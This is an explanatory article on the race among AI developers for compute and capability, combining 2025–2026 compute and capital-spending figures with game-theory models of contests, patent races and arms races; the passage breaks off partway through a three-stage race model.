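# Compute and capability races among several AI developers

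## Who is racing, and what does it mean to be ahead?

The AI race is the competition among companies, and among the countries where they are based, to build the most capable artificial intelligence. The current race began in November 2022, when the San Francisco company OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT. Large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, learn from large amounts of text and can write, answer questions, program computers and, more recently, carry out long tasks with little supervision. They improve when developers train them with more computing power, so the competition is now largely for chips, data centres and electricity. Several companies in at least two countries are near the top, and none of them controls how the others compete.

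A developer is a company or state project that trains its own advanced models rather than building products on somebody else's. The main American developers are OpenAI; Anthropic, which makes the Claude models; Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory; Meta Superintelligence Labs, a division of Facebook's parent company; and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, formerly xAI and now part of SpaceX. Chinese developers include DeepSeek, Z.ai (also known as Zhipu AI), MiniMax, Moonshot AI, Alibaba and ByteDance. Several of the Chinese firms publish their models' weights, the learned numbers that let anyone with enough hardware run the models. Europe's best-known independent developer is Mistral AI in Paris. Google DeepMind has its head office in London, but its chips come from its American parent. Europe otherwise matters mostly as a place to put data centres, though OpenAI paused a British project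 over energy costs and dropped a Norwegian one, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says it hit its 10 gigawatt compute goal*.

Both companies and countries are racing. Companies compete for customers, staff and chips. Countries, above all the United States and China, also use tools that no company has, such as the limits the US government has placed since 2022 on exports of advanced AI chips to China. OpenAI and Anthropic are rivals as companies but count as the same side in the race between countries. The number of competitors therefore depends on which race is being counted, and it can change. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about the coming years of AI, assumed that China would hold a steady share of about 12% of the world's AI computing power but would combine it in one national effort, turning half a dozen Chinese developers into one. The two countries are further apart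 in revenue than in computing power. China's six leading AI firms earn about 10% of what OpenAI and Anthropic together earn from AI, according to *Leading AI companies*, a set of databases from the research institute Epoch AI, which tracks trends in the field.

### Compute, frontier and lag

Compute is the chips, data centres and electricity that developers use to train and run AI models. A developer's compute stock is the compute it can use at a given date, whether owned or rented. Ownership is a poor guide to this stock because OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of their compute. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* estimates that five American technology companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) own over 70% of the world's AI compute, with Google alone owning about a quarter. Google also rents chips to Anthropic, a competitor of its own AI laboratory.

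The two common units of computing power are gigawatts of electrical power and H100-equivalents, named after a widely used Nvidia chip. To calculate H100-equivalents, Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) divides the number of 8-bit operations a chip can perform per second by the H100's figure, then multiplies by the number of chips. Each of Google's seventh-generation TPUs counts as about 2.3 H100-equivalents, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million.

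The build rate is how fast a compute stock grows, and it depends on the unit of measurement. OpenAI had about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025, roughly tripling each year. Newer chips do more work per watt, so the same stock grew faster in H100-equivalents, about fourfold a year or 17-fold over the two years, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

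The frontier is the capability of the best model that any developer has at a given date. The leader is the developer ahead on some stated measure, a laggard is any developer behind it that is still competing, and the lag is the time the laggard needs to reach what the leader has now. A capability index makes it possible to put a lag in months. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many tests into one scale, with 130 fixed for Claude 3.5 Sonnet of June 2024 and 150 for OpenAI's GPT-5 of August 2025. Since September 2024 the frontier on this index has risen by 14 points a year, as Epoch AI found, so that

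lag in months ≈ 12 × (frontier score − own score) / 14.

OpenAI's o1 scored 142.7 in December 2024, and its successor o3 scored 147.1 in April 2025. The gap of 4.4 points converts to just under four months, which matches the four months between the two releases. A developer whose best model matched o1 on the day o3 came out would have been about four months behind. The conversion works only while the frontier rises at a steady rate. It measures how long ago the frontier was at the lagging developer's level, which is only a good guess at how long that developer needs to reach the current frontier.

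### Who has the most compute

In April 2026 OpenAI sent its investors a memo with the subject line "Compute is the ballgame", which Kim reviewed in *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors*. OpenAI put its own capacity in 2025 at 1.9 gigawatts and Anthropic's at 1.4. Tangermann's *OpenAI’s Latest Thing It’s Bragging About Is Actually Kind of Sad* reports that OpenAI planned to have 30 gigawatts by 2030, expected Anthropic to have seven or eight by the end of 2027, and called its lead "materially ahead and widening". These are a competitor's claims, made while both companies were preparing to go public. The two forecasts are also for different years. Quartz (2026) provides a closer comparison with Anthropic's seven or eight gigawatts, reporting that OpenAI expected its own capacity to reach the low double digits of gigawatts within a year.

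Later estimates for the end of 2025 support OpenAI's claim that it was ahead of Anthropic but leave the size of the gap uncertain. Epoch AI puts OpenAI at 1.74 million H100-equivalents and Anthropic at 1.19 million. The Anthropic estimate is not fully independent of OpenAI's claim, because Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) starts from OpenAI's figure of 1.4 gigawatts for Anthropic, allows for a true value anywhere from 1.0 to 1.9, and multiplies by about 865 H100-equivalents per megawatt. One outside check is Amazon's Project Rainier campus in Indiana, built for Anthropic, which held about 470,000 H100-equivalents by then. Anthropic also rented many more chips elsewhere. Another check is Anthropic's reported cloud computing bill for 2025, which was only 42% of OpenAI's and would suggest a wider gap than OpenAI's memo did.

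The memo's forecast now looks less accurate. Parekh (2026), drawing on reporting by The Information, puts Anthropic at 5 gigawatts in 2026, 9.5 in 2027 and over 15 in 2028 in *AI*, an October newsletter post. That is above the range OpenAI had given its investors. By September Anthropic had signed for at least 14.8 gigawatts within eleven months, according to 龙's *IPO前的军备竞赛*, an article on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn. In November Epoch AI found that Anthropic's spending on compute was growing fourfold a year, compared with threefold at OpenAI. If those rates hold, the gap in spending is closing.

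However, a developer may not yet have the compute it has contracted for. OpenAI announced that it had reached 10 gigawatts, years ahead of its 2029 target, but that total included capacity it had only contracted for, three gigawatts of it in the preceding 90 days. *OpenAI and Anthropic scramble for smaller data centers* (Uko, 2026) reports that in September 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic were looking for sites of 20 to 30 megawatts because their gigawatt projects were running late. Spending totals also depend on what is counted. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) takes the figure in its title from Anthropic's IPO filing, while Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* adds up the deals in the same filing to about $800 billion, including estimates for chips due between 2028 and 2031.

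SpaceXAI shows that a developer's planned compute can differ greatly from the compute it has. In 2025 SemiAnalysis expected the company's Colossus 2 data centre to put it ahead of Meta and Anthropic by the third quarter, according to The Decoder's *Semianalysis says Colossus 2 puts xAI ahead of Meta and Anthropic*, but Epoch AI ranked it fifth at the end of that year. In 2026 SpaceXAI rented the older Colossus 1, with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, to its competitor Anthropic, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). That was more than half of the compute its two Memphis sites had held at the end of 2025.

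### Compute and capability rank developers differently

No single score shows who has the best model. Besides the Epoch index, there are ratings from Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests and ranks models. In November 2026, four models from Anthropic, one from Google and one from DeepSeek held places ten to fifteen in one ranking on Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations*. All six scored between 1730 and 1753 points, with error margins of around 20 either way. The table lists such scores alongside compute and plans. Scores on the two scales are not comparable, and the models named are recent examples, not always a developer's best.

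| Developer | Compute in use, December 2025, in millions of H100-equivalents (90% range) | Plans | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 (1.25–2.19) | 30 GW by 2030 | Epoch index 150 (GPT-5, August 2025) |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 (1.01–2.55) | Depend on Google's division of its own fleet | Epoch index 144.6 (Gemini 2.5 Pro, March 2025); Artificial Analysis 1733 (Gemini 4 Carbon, October 2026) |
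| Anthropic | 1.19 (0.84–1.72) | 5 GW in 2026, 9.5 in 2027, over 15 in 2028 | Artificial Analysis 1753 (Claude Fable 5.2, November 2026) |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 (0.61–1.64) | "Industry-leading levels of compute"; large rental contracts from late 2025 | Trying to catch up (May 2026) |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 (0.55–0.70) | Colossus 2 to reach about 1.4 million H100-equivalents | Grok 4 weaker than Claude Sonnet 4, especially in coding (2025) |
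| DeepSeek | No comparable estimate | – | Artificial Analysis 1746 (V4.1 Flash, October 2026) |
| Z.ai | No comparable estimate | – | Six to seven months behind the best closed models in cyber tasks (GLM-5.3, October 2026) |

The compute ranges for OpenAI and Google DeepMind overlap so much that either may have been first. The order changes when developers are ranked by capability. In May 2026 Epoch AI judged Google DeepMind to be behind OpenAI and Anthropic in agentic coding, in which a model writes and tests software on its own, although it probably had more compute than Anthropic. The difference between the two rankings is clearer for DeepSeek. Epoch AI believes that the five American developers had the most compute in 2025 and 2026, which would put DeepSeek below them, but its model is level with those of Anthropic and Google in that part of the ranking, within the margin of error. Stanford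 HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found similarly close scores in tests of professional work such as tax and legal reasoning, where as little as three percentage points separated the top 15 models. Leads on these scales are also short-lived. Epoch AI notes that no model since GPT-4 has stayed on top of its index for as long as GPT-4 did, which was about a year.

Part of the reason is how developers use their compute. Some of it goes to serving customers, which means running finished models for paying and free users. Some goes to capability research, which covers experiments, training new models and the trial runs that come before. The rest goes to safety research, which studies how models behave and how people can keep them under control. Only capability research advances the frontier directly. Serving customers helps later by bringing in revenue. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic took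 in $16.3 billion while spending $2.4 billion on compute for paying customers. Safety research may also help, since a model that follows instructions more reliably is more useful, and the line between the two kinds of research is not sharp.

The proportions differ between developers and change from year to year. OpenAI split its compute about evenly between research and serving in 2025, according to figures collected by Epoch AI. Tom's Hardware calculated from Anthropic's filing that paying customers accounted for at most 44% of the company's compute spending in the first half of 2025 and at most 27% a year later, when training, research and internal use accounted for at least 66%. Neither breakdown lists safety research separately, so these figures don't show how much compute it receives.

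A rough calculation shows how much the share of compute given to research matters. At the end of 2025 OpenAI had about 46% more compute than Anthropic, by the medians in the table. If OpenAI gave half of its compute to research and Anthropic already gave two thirds, they had about 870,000 and 790,000 H100-equivalents for research, a difference of about 10%. Google DeepMind may have been ahead of both, since Epoch AI thinks it plausible that it had more research compute than OpenAI in 2025, on the order of a million H100-equivalents. Anthropic's research share was high partly because it kept chips for research even though it had too few to meet customer demand, a choice open to any developer that is behind in total compute.

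### The world's stock of AI chips

Developers draw on a common pool of chips, which has grown very fast. By the end of 2025, chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI estimates that 16 million of these were running if chips took one quarter to install, and 12 million if they took two. The five American developers in the table together had about 6.1 million. The rest served recommendation systems for advertising and social media, smaller developers, and models for images, biology or robotics.

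Estimates of how fast AI computing power is growing have come down. Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity doubles every 7 months, Epoch research finds* gave a rate of 3.3-fold a year since 2022. In October 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the computing power of chips sold each quarter had grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months, after a surge in 2023. The newer rate is for sales, which add to the stock of computing power. If sales keep growing at a constant rate, the stock will eventually grow at the same rate, but until then the two rates can differ, and the stock about tripled in 2025.

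OpenAI's compute grew faster than that, and Anthropic's probably did too. No developer's compute can grow faster than the world's total indefinitely. Epoch AI illustrates this with two developers that together hold 20% of the world's AI compute and quadruple their stock every year while the world's triples. Their share after *t* years is 20% × (4/3)^*t*, which doubles in about two and a half years and reaches about 80% within five. After that, they can grow only as fast as factories and power stations allow, or by taking chips from each other. To keep up fourfold growth from there, the industry would have to more than double its investment every year, starting from about $1 trillion.

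### A contest, an equilibrium and a shared hazard

Three ideas from game theory, the mathematics of choices that depend on what others choose, describe most of what is at stake among rival AI developers.

A contest is a game in which each player spends to raise its chance of winning a prize and cannot recover what it spent, whether it wins or loses. In the simplest version, a player's chance equals its share of all spending, as in a raffle. If two developers compete for a prize worth 100 and each spends 25, each has an even chance of winning and an expected gain of 50 − 25 = 25. This version leaves out that real developers keep some of what they buy, since chips can serve customers after a lost race, and that second place may be worth a good deal.

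An equilibrium is a set of choices from which no player gains by changing its choice alone. If both developers spend 25, they are in equilibrium, and each expects to gain 25. A developer that raised its spending to 30 would increase its chance of winning to 30/55, but its expected gain would fall to 24.5. If it cut its spending to 20, its expected gain would fall to 24.4. An equilibrium need not be good for the players. If both spent 10, each would still have an even chance of winning and would expect to gain 40. But either could then raise its spending to 20, win two times in three and expect to gain 46.7, so spending would not stay at 10 unless something held both developers to it.

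A hazard is the chance per unit of time of a catastrophe, given that none has happened yet. It is shared when a catastrophe that starts with one developer harms all the developers and the public. Suppose, for illustration, that each of three developers independently adds a hazard of 1% a year. The total is 3% a year, and the chance of a catastrophe within ten years is 1 − e^(−0.3), or 26%. If one developer stops, that chance falls to 18%. All three developers and the public benefit, but only the one that stopped gives up its chance of the prize. A purely self-interested developer will therefore take more risk than the group would choose.

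### What a third participant adds

Much of the theory of races and of deterrence starts from two sides. Some situations cannot arise with two.

In a race among three or more developers, one can be behind the leader and also have a rival close behind it. In a race between two, the one behind has nobody below who could overtake it. At the end of 2025, Anthropic had less compute than OpenAI and only slightly more than Meta, close enough that the ranges for Anthropic and Meta overlapped. If a developer in that position slows down to test a model more thoroughly, it falls further behind the leader and may also be overtaken by the rival below it.

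A race among three or more developers also allows coalitions. An agreement between two developers covers everyone in a two-way race, but among three, any two can combine against or without the third by sharing chips, pooling research or backing the same law. One lagging developer strengthened its position by renting Colossus 1 from another. The deal was commercial and may not have been intended as an alliance, but it still changed the balance with OpenAI. At the level of states, the American government may also bring its developers into a coalition that they did not form themselves.

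A third developer can also gain when two others agree to cut back. In the two-player raffle, developers that both halve their spending from 25 to 12.5 keep their even chances and save the full 12.5 each. If three developers each spend 22 on the same prize, each expects to gain about 11. If two of them agree to halve their spending while the third continues to spend 22, the third's chance of winning rises from a third to a half and its expected gain rises from 11 to 28. The two that cut back expect to gain 14 instead of 11, but each one's chance of winning falls from a third to a quarter. If they care more about winning than about the money saved, the agreement leaves them worse off.

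## Does each developer invest more when there are more rivals?

In the last example, each of the three developers spends 22 on the race, less than the 25 each would spend if there were only two, but the three spend more in total. Economists have studied how new rivals affect spending in contests for political favours, patents and weapons. In some of their models each competitor spends more when a rival joins, and in others each spends less. The result depends largely on whether competitors pay once at the start or keep paying until somebody wins. It also depends on whether they weigh their chances of winning or simply react to each other's build-up.

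### The Tullock contest

Economists call the simple raffle a Tullock contest, after the economist Gordon Tullock. Suppose *n* equal players compete for a prize worth *V*. A player that spends *x* while its rivals together spend *S* expects to gain

*V* × *x*/(*x* + *S*) − *x*.

It does best to keep spending until another dollar adds only a dollar to its expected winnings, which happens when *VS*/(*x* + *S*)² = 1. Equal players all spend the same amount, so *S* = (*n* − 1)*x*, and solving for *x* gives

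spending per player = *V*(*n* − 1)/*n*²

total spending = *V*(*n* − 1)/*n*.

Each player spends less as rivals join, but total spending rises towards the full value of the prize. For a prize of 100, two players spend 25 each (50 in total), three spend 22.2 each (66.7 in total), and five spend 16 each (80 in total).

A new rival does not always have this discouraging effect. If a player's rivals spend a total of *S*, its best response is to spend √(*VS*) − *S*, which rises with *S* when the rivals are weak and falls once they are strong. The player should spend 21.6 if its rivals together spend 10, 25 if they spend 25, and only 16 if they spend 64. Two equal players are at the peak, so a third equal player lowers what each of them spends. *The theory of contests*, Corchón's survey of these models, shows that equal players also each spend less as their number grows when total spending raises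 the value of the prize. A player whose costs are far above its rivals' may spend nothing.

The size of the prize matters more than the number of players. Doubling the prize doubles everyone's spending, and a prize of 156 would make five players spend 25 each. A larger prize also attracts more players. In Corchón's model, players can either enter the contest or earn a fixed return elsewhere. If that return is 4, a prize of 100 attracts five players, who spend 16 each, and a prize of 400 attracts ten, who spend 36 each. Someone who saw only the number of players and their spending might conclude that having more rivals makes each player spend more, when the larger prize caused both increases.

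In the basic contest, all players choose at once. *Optimal Sequential Contests* (2018) examines players who move in turn and can see what the earlier ones spent. An early player can then spend more to discourage the later ones, who cut back by less than the early player added. Three players moving one after another spend 78.9 in all, compared with 66.7 for three players who choose at once and 75 for four. Large technology companies announce investment plans for the year and revise them every quarter, so they are closer to taking turns than to choosing in secret. The review of earlier work in *evolutionary equilibrium in contests* reports that people in laboratory experiments also frequently spend more than the equilibrium amount.

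Adding rivals can reduce each firm's investment even when several firms can profit at once. In *A differential game analysis of R&D in oligopoly with differentiated goods* (2019), firms sell similar but distinct products. As the number of firms grows, each invests less in research, but the industry's total investment rises. *Racing to Ruin* (2026), a model of AI firms that share a risk of disaster, also uses Tullock's formula to divide a continuing flow of profits rather than one final prize.

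### Patent races and the timing of costs

A patent race is a contest over time, in which the first firm to make a discovery takes the prize. The more a firm spends, the higher its chance of making the discovery in any given year. Loury (1979), in *Market Structure And Innovation*, assumed that each firm pays the whole cost of its research at the start. He found that each firm invests less as rivals join, although the first discovery comes sooner because more firms are trying. Lee and Wilde (1980), in their own *Market Structure And Innovation*, assumed that firms pay a running cost until one of them succeeds. With that one change, each firm invests more as rivals join.

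Let *h* be a firm's chance of success per year, *H* the combined chance of its rivals, *x* its spending and *V* the prize. Ignoring interest, a firm in Loury's race expects to gain

*Vh*/(*h* + *H*) − *x*,

which is the Tullock contest with chances of success in place of spending. In Lee and Wilde's race, *x* is spending per year and the race lasts 1/(*h* + *H*) years on average, so the firm expects to gain

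(*Vh* − *x*)/(*h* + *H*).

The table shows results for both races, assuming a prize of 100 and a yearly chance of success of 0.1√*x* for a firm that spends *x*. This formula is only an illustration, and it gives diminishing returns, since a firm must spend four times as much to double its chance.

| Number of firms | Loury: each pays at the start | Loury: average years to first success | Lee and Wilde: each pays per year | Lee and Wilde: average years to first success | Lee and Wilde: each pays over the whole race |
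|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12.5 | 1.41 | 11.1 | 1.50 | 16.7 |
| 3 | 11.1 | 1.00 | 16.0 | 0.83 | 13.3 |
| 5 | 8.0 | 0.71 | 19.8 | 0.45 | 8.9 |

In Loury's race, a new rival makes it more likely that a firm's money will buy nothing, and the firm recovers none of it by losing early. In Lee and Wilde's race, firms stop paying when anyone wins. The winner collects the prize but gives up the gain it could still expect from staying in the race. With two firms, that expected gain is 33, so winning adds 67. With five firms, it is only 11, so winning adds 89, which gives each firm more reason to spend faster to win first.

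Whether each developer invests more when there are more rivals depends on whether one measures annual or total spending, so the two models are closer than their main results suggest. In this example, each firm in Lee and Wilde's model spends more per year as rivals join, but the race ends so much sooner that it spends less in total.

Data centres mostly fit Loury's assumption. Somebody has to order the chips, construct the building and secure the electricity long before a model trains there. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026), an analyst's post on spending by large technology companies, reports that at the end of September 2026 Google had $924 billion in future purchase commitments and another $152 billion in obligations that included leases not yet begun. Research spending is closer to Lee and Wilde's assumption, because developers pay for salaries, experiments and electricity month by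 month and can reduce this spending if the race ends.

Rented chips used to be a running cost too, because startups could rent them without a long commitment. Cloud providers now require contracts of several years, with up-front payments often as high as 30%, according to Hindustan Times' *The desperate hunt for AI computing power is upending Silicon Valley*. This moves renters such as OpenAI and Anthropic from Lee and Wilde's situation towards Loury's. If the two models carry over to AI, another rival should make a developer less willing to sign such contracts but more willing to spend on research.

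Neither model matches the AI race closely. The AI race has no single discovery after which payments stop, and developers can recover part of what they spend on chips, which lowers the real cost of competing. If two players in the Tullock contest could recover half of their spending, each would spend 50 instead of 25. In both patent races, firms also choose their effort only once. *On the Trail of Lost Pennies* (2022) traces a later line of models, begun by Harris and Vickers in 1987, in which firms adjust their effort as they move ahead or fall behind.

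### Richardson's arms-race equations

Lewis Fry Richardson, a British mathematician and meteorologist, described arms races in which nobody calculates the chance of winning a prize. Each party builds in response to its rivals' weapons, and the cost of its own weapons holds it back. For *n* parties,

d*xᵢ*/d*t* = Σ *kᵢⱼxⱼ* − *aᵢxᵢ* + *gᵢ*, with the sum taken over every rival *j*.

Here *xᵢ* is the stock of weapons held by party *i*, *kᵢⱼ* is how strongly it reacts to party *j*, and *aᵢ* is how much its own costs restrain it. The last term, *gᵢ*, stands for grievances or ambitions that would make it build even without a threat. If all the parties are equal, each one's stock changes at the rate

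[*k*(*n* − 1) − *a*]*x* + *g*.

The parties' stocks level off only if their combined reaction, *k*(*n* − 1), is smaller than the restraint, *a*. If *k* = 0.4 and *a* = 1, the combined reaction is 0.4 with two parties and 0.8 with three, so the stocks level off in both races. If *g* is 10, each party stops at 16.7 in a race of two and at 50 in a race of three. With four parties, the combined reaction is 1.2, so the stocks grow without limit, at a rate that approaches 20% per unit of time.

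The number of parties matters far more in Richardson's model than in the Tullock contest, and adding rivals makes each party spend more rather than less. This is because Richardson's parties react to every extra rival with the same strength, whatever the total cost, while a player in the Tullock contest cuts back when the field is too crowded for the spending to be worthwhile.

Alliances can calm such a race, because allies do not arm against each other. If the four parties above form two pairs, each has only two rivals to react to, and the race settles again. Hunter's *Mathematical Models of a Three-Nation Arms Race* (1980) predicts that when all three nations are rivals and each fears an alliance of the other two, the race grows without limit. When two ally against the third, it predicts an initial increase until the weaker side approaches parity. The unlimited growth fits the equal-party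 equation if each nation tries to match the combined stock of the other two, because *k* then equals *a*, and *k*(*n* − 1) exceeds *a* once there are three parties. American AI developers resemble allies only in the race between countries, and they still react to each other in business.

*Stability analysis of Richardson models with delay for confrontation between two countries* (2026) adds a delay to each country's response to the other's weapons, and the race can then cycle through fear, building, fatigue and renewed fear. AI investment could overshoot and fall back in the same way, because data centres take years to plan and build. However, Richardson's equations have fit data poorly, for example in a study of the Ethiopian–Eritrean war of 1998–2000. They are more useful for showing how a crowded race could become unstable than for predicting how much anyone will spend.

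### Spending on data centres

Capital spending, the money companies put into buildings and equipment, is the best public record of the AI build-out. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta spent $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Fitzgerald puts this at 84% of what they spent in all of 2024, which implies a 2024 total of about $250 billion. Their plans for 2026 total $720 billion to $740 billion, nearly three times the 2024 total. The table shows spending and plans by company, in billions of dollars. The 2025 figures are calculated from the growth rates Fitzgerald gives, except Microsoft's, which is the four-company total minus the other three.

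| Company | Third quarter of 2025 | Third quarter of 2026 | Plan for 2026, as of January | Plan for 2026, as of October |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 36 | 78.7 | 200 | 220 |
| Google | 24 | 51.4 | 175–185 | 195–205 |
| Microsoft | 35 | 45.2 | over 140 (estimate) | 170 |
| Meta | 19 | 34.9 | 115–135 | 135–145 |
| Total | 114 | 210 | over 640 | 720–740 |

Investment totals vary a little depending on how leased equipment is counted. *Yapay zekâ için servet harcadılar! 9 ayda 497 milyar dolarlık yatırım* gives $497 billion for the first nine months of 2026, up from $257 billion in the same months of 2025, while Fitzgerald's total is over $515 billion. The trend is the same in both. SpaceX, which owns SpaceXAI, is increasing its investment even faster from a smaller base. It plans to invest $88.1 billion in 2026 and $278 billion in 2027, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900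 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*.

These figures imperfectly measure what each developer invests, because Amazon and Microsoft build largely for others. Those others include OpenAI and Anthropic, whose own spending on compute has grown even faster.

In the Tullock contest, new rivals cannot explain an increase of this size. Adding players to a two-player contest can at most double total spending, from 50 to 100, and it lowers spending per player. Going from four players to five raises the total by less than 7%. The same five American developers led in compute in both 2025 and 2026, so not many new rivals had joined the leaders either. If the contest model is right, companies must now see the prize as much larger or their spending as easier to recover. Richardson's equations could produce such growth without any new entrant if the existing companies react strongly enough to each other.

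All four companies raised their spending plans between January and July. They may have been reacting to each other, or each may have seen the same rise in customer orders. By October, their plans for 2026 had mostly levelled off. Meta raised the lower end of its range by $5 billion, while Microsoft cut its plan by $5 billion because other firms were late in delivering capacity. But Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more" in 2027, and Google expects a significant increase.

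Executives give reasons that fit both explanations. In July 2024 Sundar Pichai, Alphabet's chief executive, told analysts that investing too little was a far greater risk than investing too much, partly because Alphabet could find other uses for surplus equipment. In October 2026 Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, called AI a "once in a lifetime opportunity" and said that spreading the investment over 25 years would be more convenient but that the market does not allow it. For smaller companies, the two risks are closer in size. Zach Bratun-Glennon, an investor in AI startups, told the Wall Street Journal that a startup that buys too much compute could go bankrupt, while one that buys too little could lose its growth and anger its users.

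Even the simple contest somewhat supports Pichai's view. With two players and a prize of 100, each expects to gain 25 at equilibrium. Overspending by 10 lowers that gain by 1.7, while underspending by 10 lowers it by 2.5. The difference is modest, and for a company that had borrowed to build, much larger errors would make overspending the worse mistake.

### Competition for scarce chips and power

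In the models so far, a player can buy as much effort as it wants at a fixed price. AI developers instead buy from a limited supply of chips and electricity, so one developer's purchase can leave another short. If a year's supply of chips were fixed and went to those willing to pay, each developer's share of the chips would equal its share of the spending. If there were only two developers and both doubled their budgets, each would get the same number of chips as before at twice the price.

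The supply of chips is growing, but prices have still risen. The hourly cost of renting Nvidia's H100 chips on a one-year contract rose by 60% in a year, according to SemiAnalysis figures published in Hindustan Times. A developer that spent 60% more on these rentals would have rented no more H100s than before. In April 2026, Semafor also reported rising chip costs, at a time when OpenAI was announcing that growing demand meant it had to build compute faster. Spending figures therefore overstate how much competition increases developers' computing power.

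Scarcity also gives companies a reason to buy capacity before they need it. Some contract for more than they expect to use, in case they cannot get it later. This leaves less for other companies, which gives them more reason to reserve early too. A company that owns chips and also trains models can refuse to supply a rival. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, asked Meta for capacity in 2026, and Meta decided against it for the time being. Anthropic obtained more than 300 megawatts from SpaceX instead, in a deal worth up to $45 billion over the coming years.

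Places to put the chips are also scarce, so OpenAI and Anthropic have been looking for small sites. Regulation and local opposition slow the construction of new sites. For a developer that needs electricity this year, a rival's contract for an existing site can matter more than the rival's plan for a giant campus in 2030.

These pressures affect newcomers most. After leading developers took up much of the available compute, cloud providers began asking startups for long contracts, large down payments and sometimes a guarantor. Heavy investment by the leaders can therefore reduce the number of rivals, which makes it even harder to tell from the historical record how the number of rivals affects investment.

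### Customer demand as an explanation

Customer demand would also lead companies to build quickly, even if they had no rivals. Revenue from Microsoft's cloud business, Azure, grew by 48% in the third quarter of 2026, and Google Cloud's more than doubled. Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, said that the company still had more demand than it could supply (Chittum, 2026, *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*). In a survey of 180 technology executives at large American companies, 73% said their companies expected to raise their AI budgets over the next year and none planned a cut, according to PYMNTS's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff*.

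This evidence makes it likely that much of the building would have happened without a race. It does not completely separate demand from rivalry, because some of the largest cloud customers are AI developers. When Anthropic rents chips from Amazon or Google to train its next model, the cloud company records the rental as customer demand, but Anthropic may be renting the chips to keep up with OpenAI. Growth in cloud revenue therefore includes some of the spending it is supposed to explain.

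Meta provides a better test because it has no cloud business on the scale of the other three. Its capital spending still rose 80% in a year. The company describes its Muse model as very expensive to run and expects it to become profitable only once costs fall and revenue grows. Meta is investing before the customer demand exists, so current demand cannot explain its spending, although expected future demand could.

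The companies' willingness to spend more than their current income also suggests that demand is not their only reason to invest. Google, Meta and Amazon together had $36.4 billion left after capital spending in the third quarter of 2025, but fell short by $45.2 billion a year later, according to Finance.ua. Alphabet and Meta stopped buying back their own shares, on which they had spent over $66 billion in the first nine months of 2025. Alphabet's shares fell by almost 13% in a day after its results, partly because growth in its search business had slowed. A monopolist confident of future customers might also accept these costs, but it could more easily wait for chips to become cheaper. Jassy's complaint that he cannot spread the investment over 25 years makes more sense if a competitor would serve the customers in the meantime.

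A spending cut by one company would be clearer evidence than another year of increases. In a November 2026 survey of fund managers that PYMNTS cites, 52% expected at least one large cloud company to announce such a cut within six months. If its rivals took over the chips and sites it gave up, that would point to scarcity and unmet demand. If they also cut back while their customers' orders held steady, that would suggest they had been building partly to keep up with each other.

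## When do those behind keep racing, and how do they catch up?

A company that cut its spending while its rivals kept building would probably fall behind and have to decide whether to try to catch up. Most of the models in the last section don't cover that decision because no firm in them is ever ahead. In the 1980s economists began to study races in which firms watch each other's progress and can change their effort or quit during the race. In some of these models even the smallest lead ends the race at once, while in others the firm behind keeps going and sometimes wins.

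### Why a small lead can end a race

*Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, 1983) considers two firms trying to make the same discovery. A firm's chance of success grows with the time it has spent on research. The patent is valuable enough for one firm to pursue alone, but if both carry on until one succeeds, both expect to lose money. One firm starts slightly earlier. Because both work at the same pace, the late starter can never overtake its rival in experience, so it quits immediately, even though it could still win by luck.

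The argument works backwards from a later point in the race. If both firms kept racing, the early starter would eventually have enough experience to expect a profit even with a competitor, while the late starter was still just short of that point. From then on the early starter would stay whatever happened, and the late starter would have to quit. Both firms can foresee this. The late starter could profit only if its rival gave up first, and its rival has no reason to, so the late starter saves its money by leaving at the beginning. Economists call this ε-preemption, after the mathematical symbol for an arbitrarily small quantity.

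Preemption fails if the firm behind has some way of taking the lead, which Fudenberg and colleagues call leapfrogging. This can happen by luck if research has two stages, because a less experienced firm may finish the first stage first, and the former leader may then quit. It can also happen by surprise. In a second version of the race, each firm sees only what its rival had achieved by the end of the last period, and moving two steps in a period costs more than twice as much as moving one. A firm one step behind can draw level by moving two steps while the leader, not yet able to react, moves one. A firm two steps behind would still be behind after doing the same, so it quits, and a larger prize does not change that.

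Suppose the prize is 100, one step costs 8 and two steps cost 20, and the leader has two steps left while the follower has three. The follower would sprint, taking two steps at once, and catch up if the leader never sprinted, but would quit if the leader always did, and then the leader's extra spending would be wasted. In equilibrium both randomize. The leader sprints one time in three, and the follower sprints about 6% of the time and otherwise quits. In this example, a one-step lead leaves only a small chance of a contest.

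Harris and Vickers (1985), in *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race*, found that the winner of a race without luck depends on how much each firm values the prize, how patient it is and how efficiently it makes progress, as well as on how far it has to go. The winner often behaves exactly as if it had no rival. Vickers (1985), in *Patent Races and Market Structure*, adds that an established firm has a further advantage if it only needs to stop a newcomer from winning. Google may be in this position because it has a search business to protect.

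### A race in three stages

Luck changes these results, and Vickers calculated by how much in a short race. Two firms must each complete three stages of research, and the first to finish takes the prize. A firm that makes an effort *x* has a chance of *x* per year of completing its current stage, and pays *x*²/2 per year. If the prize is $1 billion, an effort of 0.5 completes a stage in two years on average and costs $125 million a year. Each firm does best to follow the rule

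effort = expected gain after completing the stage − expected gain now.

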